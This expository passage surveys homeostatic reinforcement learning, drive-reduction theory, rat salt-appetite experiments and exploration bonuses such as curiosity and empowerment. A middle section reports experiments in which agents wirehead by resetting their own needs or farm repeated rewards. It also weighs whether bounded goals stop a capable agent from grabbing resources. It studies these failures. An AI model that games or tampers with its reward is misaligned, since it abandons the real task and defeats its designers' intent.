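(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

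D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its starting drive. The term in brackets is the discounted sum of all later drives. Because 1 − γ is positive, the policy that earns the most reward is the one that minimizes this sum. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the target.

The result fails if γ is 1, because then the second part disappears and the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. An animal that starved for a week and then ate would collect as much reward as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. But a brain that computed a penalty equal to the drive itself at every step would favour stability without discounting. Their explanation therefore depends on the proof's assumption that the brain rewards changes in drive.

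Hull had trouble explaining why animals sometimes deliberately move their internal state away from its target. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because the animals had learned to warm up in advance. A learner that minimises the discounted sum of all its deviations will accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends the idea to fever, in which the body tolerates a high temperature for a while because this helps to end an infection.

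The theorem holds for any targets and for a wide range of drive functions, so it doesn't determine which ones an animal has. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that homeostatic theories leave the origin of both to evolution. They also doubt that a drive is something to minimise. Because many bodily variables have lethal limits, they argue that a drive works more like a minimum requirement.

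A fixed limit on risk changes what an animal should prefer. Suppose an animal must keep its average risk of being eaten at or below 5%. A rich patch offers 10 units of food at 10% risk, a poor patch offers 3 units at 4%, and the nest offers no food at no risk. If the animal had to stay in one place, it would pick the poor patch, because the rich patch exceeds the limit. But dividing its time equally between the rich patch and the nest gives 5 units at 5% risk, which is better. An agent that maximises a single expected reward never needs to mix its choices like this, because some unmixed choice is always at least as good. How much this matters depends on whether animals really treat risk as a fixed limit, and Hamidi and Deacon present no experiment that tests this.

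Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. They leave out social rewards and novelty.

### Taste as an estimate of relief

Food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to it immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will relieve each need, and computes the reward from this estimate. The need changes only when the food or water takes effect.

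An experiment from the 1960s supports this division. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount directly to the stomach for another. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key. But in a related test that split the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount regardless of the split. Water was therefore rewarding only when the animals sensed it, even though water delivered either way reduced their thirst.

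On this account, animals like saccharin because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much it will relieve hunger. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that the animal receives for very tasty food no matter how hungry it is. With this bonus, their simulated agent eats past its target and stays above it.

When the drive is a squared distance, adding a bonus of T has the same effect on reward as raising the target by T/(2K), where K is the size of the portion, or making the brain overestimate hunger by that amount. An observer who sees only how much the animal eats therefore can't tell whether it loves sugar, has a high target, or overestimates its hunger.

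### The salt lever

If reward depends on the body's current state, an animal's reaction to something it already knows should change when that state changes. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed how fast this can happen. The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. Each time one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rats received a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

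After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of sodium, with two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of a sodium shortage. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, but they went up to the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When they tasted the solution later that day, their facial reactions were mostly the ones rats make to food they like. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, much of the attraction had gone, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

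A learner that stores one value for each cue can't do this. After 50 unpleasant squirts, the stored value of the lever is negative, and only new experience with salt that tastes good can raise it. A model of the rat has to store what the lever predicts, which is a salty taste, and when the lever appears, work out how good that taste would be.

The drive equation does this without modification. Suppose the squirt lowers the need for sodium by 1. A rat with no need overshoots its target, so the predicted reward is 0 − 1 = −1. For a rat with a need of 3, the predicted reward is 9 − 4 = 5. The simplest way to learn from such rewards is to store a value for each combination of lever and bodily state, but this would fail here because the rats had never been in the depleted state before. The experiment supports the version of Keramati and Gutkin's model that first predicts the sensory outcome and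 then values it.

Multiplying a learned value by the strength of the appetite would not work either, since a negative value times a positive number is still negative. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) instead adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the learned value. A κ of 1 leaves the value unchanged, and a large enough κ makes a negative value positive. But the sugar lever and the control lever became no more attractive, so κ would have to act only on cues for salt. Something therefore has to connect a salty taste with a shortage of sodium. The rats could not have learned this connection from experience, so it is probably innate.

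Not all of a rat's behaviour adjusts so quickly. In earlier experiments, rats with a new appetite for salt did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it in their new state. Robinson and Berridge think quick adjustment depends on a distinctive cue, such as the lever, that the brain can revalue. If they are right, a full model needs one system that revalues cues at once and another that relies on stored values.

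It is less clear which brain circuits do the revaluing. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the appetite together greatly increased a marker of neural activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) explains such responses with a reward computed from taste and bodily need. But in the 2019 study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt appetite. Dopamine may help the animal learn about salt without making it want salt.

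### A cap on total reward

The algebra behind the stability theorem also limits how much reward an agent can collect. Without discounting, every drive between the first and the last cancels out:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

This is a telescoping sum. A drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, D₀. Discounting can't raise this cap, because the earlier formula then also subtracts a nonnegative amount for every later drive.

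For example, an agent might have three needs, each at 0.5 with a target of 0, and a drive equal to the sum of their squares. Its drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Relieving all three needs at once gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows back to 0.1, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03. Relieving the needs again returns the same 0.03 and brings the total back to 0.75, which is the most any sequence of actions can earn.

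The cap on total reward depends on the agent losing reward when its needs grow. A robot that gains reward whenever its battery fills, but loses none as the battery drains, could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and refilling it. With the penalty included, the reward is closely related to potential-based shaping, a standard way to guide learning with extra rewards without changing which policy is best.

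### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a capped reward is as safe from exploitation as it seems, given how little there is to gain. The tests used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. Solving the task gives a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is fast and 0.1 if it uses every step.

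Metoyer added the three needs from the example above. Each new view slightly relieves the need to explore, taking hold of an object relieves the need to grasp, and opening a door relieves the need to open. All three needs grow at every step. Metoyer trained the agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the sum of the task reward and the fall in drive.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In half of the comparison, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero, so taking it at the start of an episode immediately gives the full reward of 0.75. Each setting had 20 runs that differed only in their random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

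| Task, growth of needs per step, normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

*Normalisation* means that PPO rescales its measures of how much better or worse than expected its actions turned out, so that they have the same spread in every batch of experience. In DoorKey overall, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer had expected about 6 solved runs in KeyCorridor but got none.

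The needs helped when the agent could not reset them. With normalisation on and slow growth, agents in DoorKey solved 20 of 20 runs with the needs and 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. When agents could reset the needs, and so give themselves the reward, they solved 1 of 20, fewer than with no extra reward.

Metoyer calls the failure *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of on the world. The trained agents pressed the reset button far less often than the term suggests. They pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when they grew faster, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. Their other choices were close to random as well. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and usually wandered until time ran out.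 Metoyer's more cautious summary is that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted its pressing to how fast the needs grew.

Agents solved the task again when each press of the reset carried a large enough penalty. They solved it in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, they learned more slowly than agents without the reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode.

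### Solving was the best policy

The reward did not favor pressing the reset button over finding the goal. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses the button once gets 0.75 and can then walk to the goal. If the walk takes 17 steps, which is typical for DoorKey, solving the task adds about 0.82 after discounting. The total is about 1.57, minus a little for needs that grow on the way.

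Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it in the real environment. At every growth rate, every layout had a solution that earned more than the cap of 0.75. The margin was smallest in DoorKey without the reset, when needs grew by 1/20 per step. The shortest path earned 0.75 or less on 35 of those layouts, but dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the return above the cap. With the reset available, the best solutions Metoyer found pressed the reset once or twice and earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

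The best policy under this reward therefore solves the task, but PPO did not find it. Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random in DoorKey would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, enough to keep its needs low throughout. It would collect most of the 0.75 before learning anything, and could then learn little from the needs except when to press. Finding the goal earns more, but an untrained agent rarely does it, and the many small rewards from pressing may mask the few large ones.

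The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 of their 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The others seem to have found the goal by accident and learned nothing from it. The penalty of 0.1 per press may have worked because it changed the reward for random behaviour. An agent that pressed 91 times would lose about 9, or twelve times the cap.

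Researchers often judge a reward function by asking what a perfect agent would do with it. By that test, Metoyer's reward was sound with or without the reset. In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect agent would gain almost nothing from the button, between 0.01 and 0.05. But whether the learner succeeded depended on the button. A designer also needs to know how much reward an untrained agent earns by acting randomly, and whether small improvements on that behaviour lead towards the task.

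### Farming, and the predictions that failed

*Farming* is a different exploit, in which the agent repeats a rewarded event in the world. For instance, it can drop the key and pick it up again to relieve the need to grasp. This is reward hacking, but the agent does not tamper with the reward signal. In DoorKey without the reset and with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

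The agents that farmed kept one need low while the other two rose nearly to their maximum, and they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in reward per episode. Because the rewards form a telescoping sum, the agents' drive must have risen from 0.75 to more than 2. With normalisation off, none of the agents farmed. In KeyCorridor, these agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them had stopped by the end.

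Metoyer wrote down predictions before running most of the experiments and reported that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed:

- A formula combining need growth, discount factor and reward size would predict how many agents farm. A lower discount factor should have cut the number to 2 of 10 at most, but it stayed at 7.
- Agents farm because they discover the key trick before the goal. Starting them in the goal room should have prevented this, but 10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20 without the change.
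- Larger rewards for relief would produce more farming when normalisation was off. No agents farmed at any size.
- Agents that could collect each event's reward only once would not count as farmers. All 10 did, because the counting rule mistook aimless behaviour for farming.
- Needs that refill would act as time pressure and speed up learning. They did not.
- Normalisation would increase repeated pressing of the reset. Every agent passed the threshold with it or without it.
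- At a price of 0.1 per press, only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. All 20 did.
- Farming would appear in KeyCorridor too, in about 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth. No agents were still farming at the end.
- At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and lost it would have partly learned the task first. Only 9% had.

In most of these cases, Metoyer tried to predict a learner's behavior from the reward function and its settings. Metoyer had written the function and knew every number in it, which is far more than anyone knows about how a rat's brain generates rewards.

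After the prediction about time pressure failed, it was also unclear why the needs had helped at all. Agents that kept only the need to explore did worse than agents with a simple bonus for unfamiliar views. In DoorKey, they solved 11 of 20 runs when the need grew very slowly and none when its growth rate was 1/160, while agents with the bonus solved 17 of 20. Most of the benefit came from the other two needs, grasping and opening. Metoyer had chosen these because the task requires a key and a door, knowledge that the homeostatic formula did not supply.

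### Are bounded rewards safer?

Some AI safety researchers recommend bounded, homeostatic goals because an agent that maximizes something has a reason to go to extremes. An agent that instead tries to keep each of its needs near a target doesn't always benefit from more, and it can't make up for neglecting one need by overindulging another. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have built a set of test environments around such goals.

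Metoyer's experiments partly support the recommendation. When Metoyer replaced the capped reward with a fixed, unlimited bonus for each event, all 20 agents farmed the bonus, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. Under the same conditions, with normalisation off, no agent farmed the capped reward. A cap therefore seems to remove an incentive to farm rewards. However, the cap did not stop the reset from ruining learning, because the reset made the capped amount so easy to collect.

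Critics of bounded goals also worry that a very capable agent might use enormous resources to make certain that its needs stay met, or build a helper whose goals are not bounded. A cap on reward does not limit what the agent does to protect that reward. Metoyer's agents were far too simple to test this.

The experiments covered two small grid worlds, one learning algorithm and nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep trying random actions, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random. The agents could also always reach the reset, usually without penalty. The results refute the claim that a capped reward is safe with any learner, but they don't show how often larger systems would fail this way.

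Animals have some protection that Metoyer's agents lacked. Saccharin can make the brain overestimate how much a drink will relieve hunger, but the hunger remains because it depends on what the body absorbs. Metoyer's reset changed the needs themselves. A designer could give an agent similar protection by measuring its needs so that its actions can change the measurements only through their effects on the world. This protection would be incomplete, since Robinson and Berridge changed their rats' need for salt overnight with two injections.

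## Rewards computed from the agent's own predictions

Keramati and Gutkin's theory leaves out novelty, which depends on the learned model, mₜ, and not on a bodily need. Engineers have written many rewards that use such a model, mostly for tasks with rare rewards. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze learns nothing until it happens to get there. A bonus for exploring gives it something to learn from on the way. The agent usually trains on the task reward plus β times the bonus, where β is a weight the designer must choose.

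*Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) sorts bonuses that use a learned model by whether they measure the model's current error, how much the model has just changed, or a feature of the environment itself, such as how much an agent can influence from its current state. A simpler bonus only counts how often the agent has visited a state.

### Counting visits

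If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

i = 1/√N(s)

The mouse in the row of chambers would get a bonus of 1 on its first visit to the tunnel, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. The bonus encourages the agent to go to places it has rarely visited, and shrinks with each visit.

In a video game almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so nearly every count would stay at one. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a standard solution called the *pseudo-count*. A model learns how probable each screen is, and the algorithm checks how much that probability would rise if the model trained on the screen once more. With ρ for the probability before and ρ′ for the probability after,

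N = 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

If one more look raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.12, the pseudo-count is 5 and the bonus is about 0.45. If it doubles the probability, the pseudo-count is 1 and the bonus is 1.

Visit counts don't measure whether an agent can learn anything from a place. An agent that counts locations will visit a room full of static as often as a room full of tools. If it counts what it sees instead, it may favor the static, because static rarely looks the same twice.

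### Prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own mistakes. The agent's model predicts the next observation, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and what happens:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

An agent rewarded for prediction error goes where its model predicts poorly. As the model improves there, the error falls and the agent moves on. But some errors never fall. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind. No model can predict every pixel, so the agent would keep being rewarded for watching the leaves.

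Their solution was to predict only some features of the scene. A second network takes two successive observations and infers which action the agent took between them. This requires only the features that the agent's actions affect, so the network can ignore the leaves. The agent then gets its reward for errors in predicting those features. But the network may also ignore important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

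Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of which were Atari games. They withheld the score, and they also withheld the signal that a game had ended because an agent can score well in some games just by trying to stay alive. With Pathak's features, the agents still scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, and losing every life brings back the familiar starting wall, so a curious agent scores points and avoids dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because game designers are good at leading players through a game. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where points had little to do with exploring or the agent explored badly, curious agents did worse than random play.

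They also built a maze containing a television that the agent could control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that giving the agent this control defeated Pathak's features. The network looks for the effects of the agent's actions, so it can filter out leaves that move by themselves but not a television that changes when the agent presses a button. The agent can therefore collect reward by creating its own surprises, without getting any further through the maze. This is called the *noisy television problem*. Researchers had known since 1991 that randomness traps curious agents.

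In *random network distillation* (RND), a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list from the same observation rather than predict what happens next. The second network's error is the reward, which is high for unfamiliar observations and low for familiar ones. Since the same picture always produces the same list, the reward soon falls for a television that flips between a few preset pictures, but it may stay high if the television keeps showing new ones.

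*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking and suggests treating the prediction error as a potential, so that the agent gets a reward for changes in the error instead of the error itself. Suppose the error is 1 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The agent gets 0.9 for turning to the television, −0.1 for each further step of watching, and −1 for looking away. As with the drives in the previous section, the agent can't build up reward by staying. However, a potential does not change which policy is best, so this bonus can help an agent learn a task but gives it no reason to explore if it has no task.

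### Learning progress

In a second proposal from 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement. The agent gets the difference between the model's error before a training step and its error afterwards:

r = error before the update − error after the update

If an agent is rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, static should produce no reward because a model can't get better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reports that neuroscientists have found that people track their own learning progress when they explore, which makes learning progress rewards a plausible model of human curiosity. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues rejected these rewards for their own agents because nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

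The simplest measurement tests the model on the observation it has just trained on. Training on a random picture makes the model slightly better at that picture, though not at the next one, so static still earns some reward. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the error the model would have made before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this expected error minus the logarithm of the current error. If the expected error for a corridor is 0.2 and the current error is 0.1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error for a television stays at 0.25, the reward averages zero.

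They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is at least proportional to the information gained and is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but they prove only a lower bound, so an observation with more reward may not carry more information.

The experiments support the claim about noise better than they support a claim that the method is better overall. In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, the agents visited 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph, both more than any rival method reached. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations was slightly ahead, with 1,276.

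The contrast was larger in a version of MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version let the agent replace its observation with random numbers:

| Bonus | States covered without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
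| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress had the smallest drop in performance when noise was added, but without noise it ranked fifth of the seven methods tested. With noise, its lead over disagreement was small compared with the variation between the five runs.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different complaint. When a model trains on one observation, it may improve or forget what it knew about others, and a reward based only on the latest observation misses this. They would rather reward the total improvement over everything the agent has seen. That would be expensive to calculate at every step, but without discounting it is a telescoping sum, like the falls in drive in the previous section. If the error for one observation is 5 when the agent sees it and eventually falls to 1, the improvements add up to 4, whatever happens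 in between. The agent can therefore get the whole amount at once:

r = current error − error that will remain after training

The last term is the *noise floor*. Nobody knows it in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. Setting the noise floor to zero reduces the formula to plain prediction error, and replacing it with the error after one update gives Schmidhuber's learning progress.

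To compare the methods, Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. Agents explored for 35,000 steps, and the researchers then measured how well each agent's model predicted the left half:

| Reward | Error on the learnable half |
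| --- | --- |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the agent's location | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Error minus the learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agents that sought prediction error therefore learned nothing about the learnable half. Four of the five older bonuses did worse than acting at random. Acting at random works well here because the grid has no walls, and it would do much worse in a maze. RND's result changed completely with its input, so a designer who chooses RND still has to decide what should count as new.

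The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400. In the last 5,000 steps, the agents spent 71% of their time in the learnable half. Estimating how hard something is to predict seems easier than predicting it. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method outside this grid.

In practice, the noise floor includes any pattern the agent's model can't learn. Two agents with the same reward formula but different learning abilities would therefore find different things interesting, and the weaker learner would ignore a pattern that the stronger one could master. Differences in curiosity between animals could come from the reward mechanism or from the animals' ability to learn.

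Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, uses prediction errors in the opposite way, rewarding the agent when they shrink in the steps after an action and penalizing it when they persist or grow. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents that never saw the task's own reward scored 243 with this rule, 81 with prediction error as the reward and 62 with RND. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, prediction error and RND both scored below −1,200, while agents with no reward scored −772. Li's agents delivered the passenger almost every time. Changing the rule's coefficients left more than 90% of its top-ranked actions unchanged, but reversing its direction changed all of them. Rewarding restored predictability suits a task like balancing a pole, but it could keep an agent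 away from anything it doesn't yet understand.

### Information gain and empowerment

Instead of measuring errors, an agent could measure how much its beliefs change. Suppose it considers several possible worlds and gives each a probability q before an observation and p afterwards. The *information gain* is

r = Σ p log₂(p/q)

If two worlds are equally likely and the observation shows which one is real, the gain is 1 bit. Static that looks the same in both worlds changes no beliefs, so the gain is 0, however surprising each picture is. The formula therefore avoids the noisy television problem, but it requires the agent to maintain probabilities over possible worlds. Hou and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale up to visual environments such as Atari games.

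*Empowerment* measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it for a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is the mutual information between the agent's action A and the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Mutual information can be written as a difference:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

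H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many next states are possible, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent in place, so there are only three possible next cells and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

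Empowerment draws an agent towards places where it has options and away from traps. A television that shows random pictures doesn't increase empowerment, because the agent can't choose which picture appears. But Belikov notes that an agent can get a high reward by staying in a small area with many reachable states. Once it has found such an area, it has no reason to look elsewhere.

### The alarm machine

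*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) tests these formulas on a single imaginary machine. The machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. *Inspection* tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. *Play* keeps the display on but doesn't tell it this. The display shows a colour that changes at random and a digit that the agent controls with buttons. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

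Viteri and colleagues judge which choice explores better by asking whether an agent could use its own records to simulate what it would have seen if it had acted differently. An agent that inspected can do this by imagining pressing the buttons, making up digits and colours by the known rule, and copying in the alarm from its records. An agent that played can't reconstruct the inspection answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring.

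They measure the failure with a quantity called *deficiency*. For a given simulation, it takes the possible world in which the simulated results differ most from the real ones, and the deficiency is this difference for the best simulation available. The difference between two sets of probabilities P and R is

d = ½ Σ |P(x) − R(x)|

An agent that inspects with probability s has a deficiency of (1 − s)/2 for the inspection answer, however long it waits. The deficiency is 0 if the agent always inspects and ½ if it always plays, which is no better than guessing.

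They then worked out what a perfect maximiser of each objective would do:

| Objective | Main source of reward | Best choice at startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-count, over 64 or more steps | A greater variety of digits and colours | Play |
| Prediction error (surprise), discounted | The random colour | Play |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged | Control over the digit | Play |
| Information gain, discounted | Learning about the alarm early | Inspection |
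| Information gain, undiscounted and without end | Learning about the alarm at any time | Either |

Surprise shows the problem most clearly. In inspection mode, the answer at startup comes with a random colour, so there are four equally likely results and the expected surprise is 2 bits. The first display in play mode also has four equally likely results, so the expected surprise is the same. After that, the live display gives another bit of surprise every second step, while the dark display gives none. The agent is therefore rewarded for seeing random colours, even though it already knows the rule that produces them and has nothing to learn from them.

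Empowerment instead fails because inspection leaves the agent with less control, even though it knows more. In play mode the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment whenever the display is active.

With discounting, an agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect because inspection delivers part of the information at once, but this advantage disappears without discounting. In the example, the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing, and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and gains 2 bits in the long run in either mode. If it chooses play and the alarm stays silent through ten chances to ring, the probability of a later alarm is only 1 in 1,025. The agent's average uncertainty approaches zero, although it never gets a definite answer. Some optimal policies therefore skip inspection when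 the objective is total information gained, regardless of when it arrives.

The agent's preferences also depend on how the objective measures changes in belief. In another example, an agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. An alternative reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once changes the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three bits separately gives 3. This reward favors the second option, even though the agent learns less, because the agent updates its beliefs three times instead of once.

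Viteri and colleagues prove that some objectives avoid these errors if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability from the start. Two such objectives are undiscounted information gain and the *Brier* reward, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities. Under these conditions, any policy that explores strictly better gets a strictly higher total. The proof covers every objective that adds up changes in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. Strict convexity means that the function's value for a mixture of two different beliefs is always lower than the average of its values for the two beliefs, so information always raises its expected value. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm machine because the delay could be any whole number, which makes the number of possible worlds infinite.

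A score can also be constructed directly from the simulation errors. It works for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate such a score in general. In a small planning study, a simplified version produced better exploration than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases, but there were no wins in an earlier benchmark.

Metoyer's agents failed because the learner did not find the best policy, which would have solved the task. In the alarm machine, the best policy is the mistake, so a better learner would make that mistake more reliably. It is unclear how often real environments force such a choice. The machine makes the agent permanently give up one source of information, and an agent that could inspect first and then switch on the display would lose nothing.

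### How well the bonuses transferred between games

Researchers have often judged exploration bonuses by how well agents play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where a player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring any points. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether success there carried over to other games. They combined the same learning algorithm with several bonuses, one at a time, tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. For comparison, they used *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some of the time.

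The bonuses helped in the game used for tuning, where ε-greedy exploration did poorly. Agents with a bonus reliably reached 2,500 points, and one of the older pseudo-count methods reached about 5,000, as many as newer methods. But in the other games that researchers consider hard to explore, such as Venture and Private Eye, there was no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better than some of the bonuses.

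Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested five games from the original Atari training set, four of which are easy to explore. Pseudo-counts lowered performance in all of them except Seaquest, while RND and Pathak's method only matched ε-greedy. The researchers conclude that much of the earlier progress on hard games probably came from better learning algorithms rather than the bonuses. Their version of RND left out techniques that had been critical to its published score, so the comparison may be unfair to it. They tested only a small part of the Atari suite.

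Earlier, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015) had added prediction-error bonuses in 14 Atari games and found that the bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert. The model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus, and the agent could not use it to decide where to go.

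These results are compatible with those of Burda and colleagues, whose agents did well in most games on curiosity alone, because the two studies used different baselines. Burda's team compared its agents with random play, while Ali Taïga and colleagues compared theirs with agents that were already learning from the score. A bonus is less useful to an agent that gets frequent points, and it can distract the agent.

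### Language models that reward themselves

A language model can compute a reward from its own confidence. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, it is

r = −(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ)

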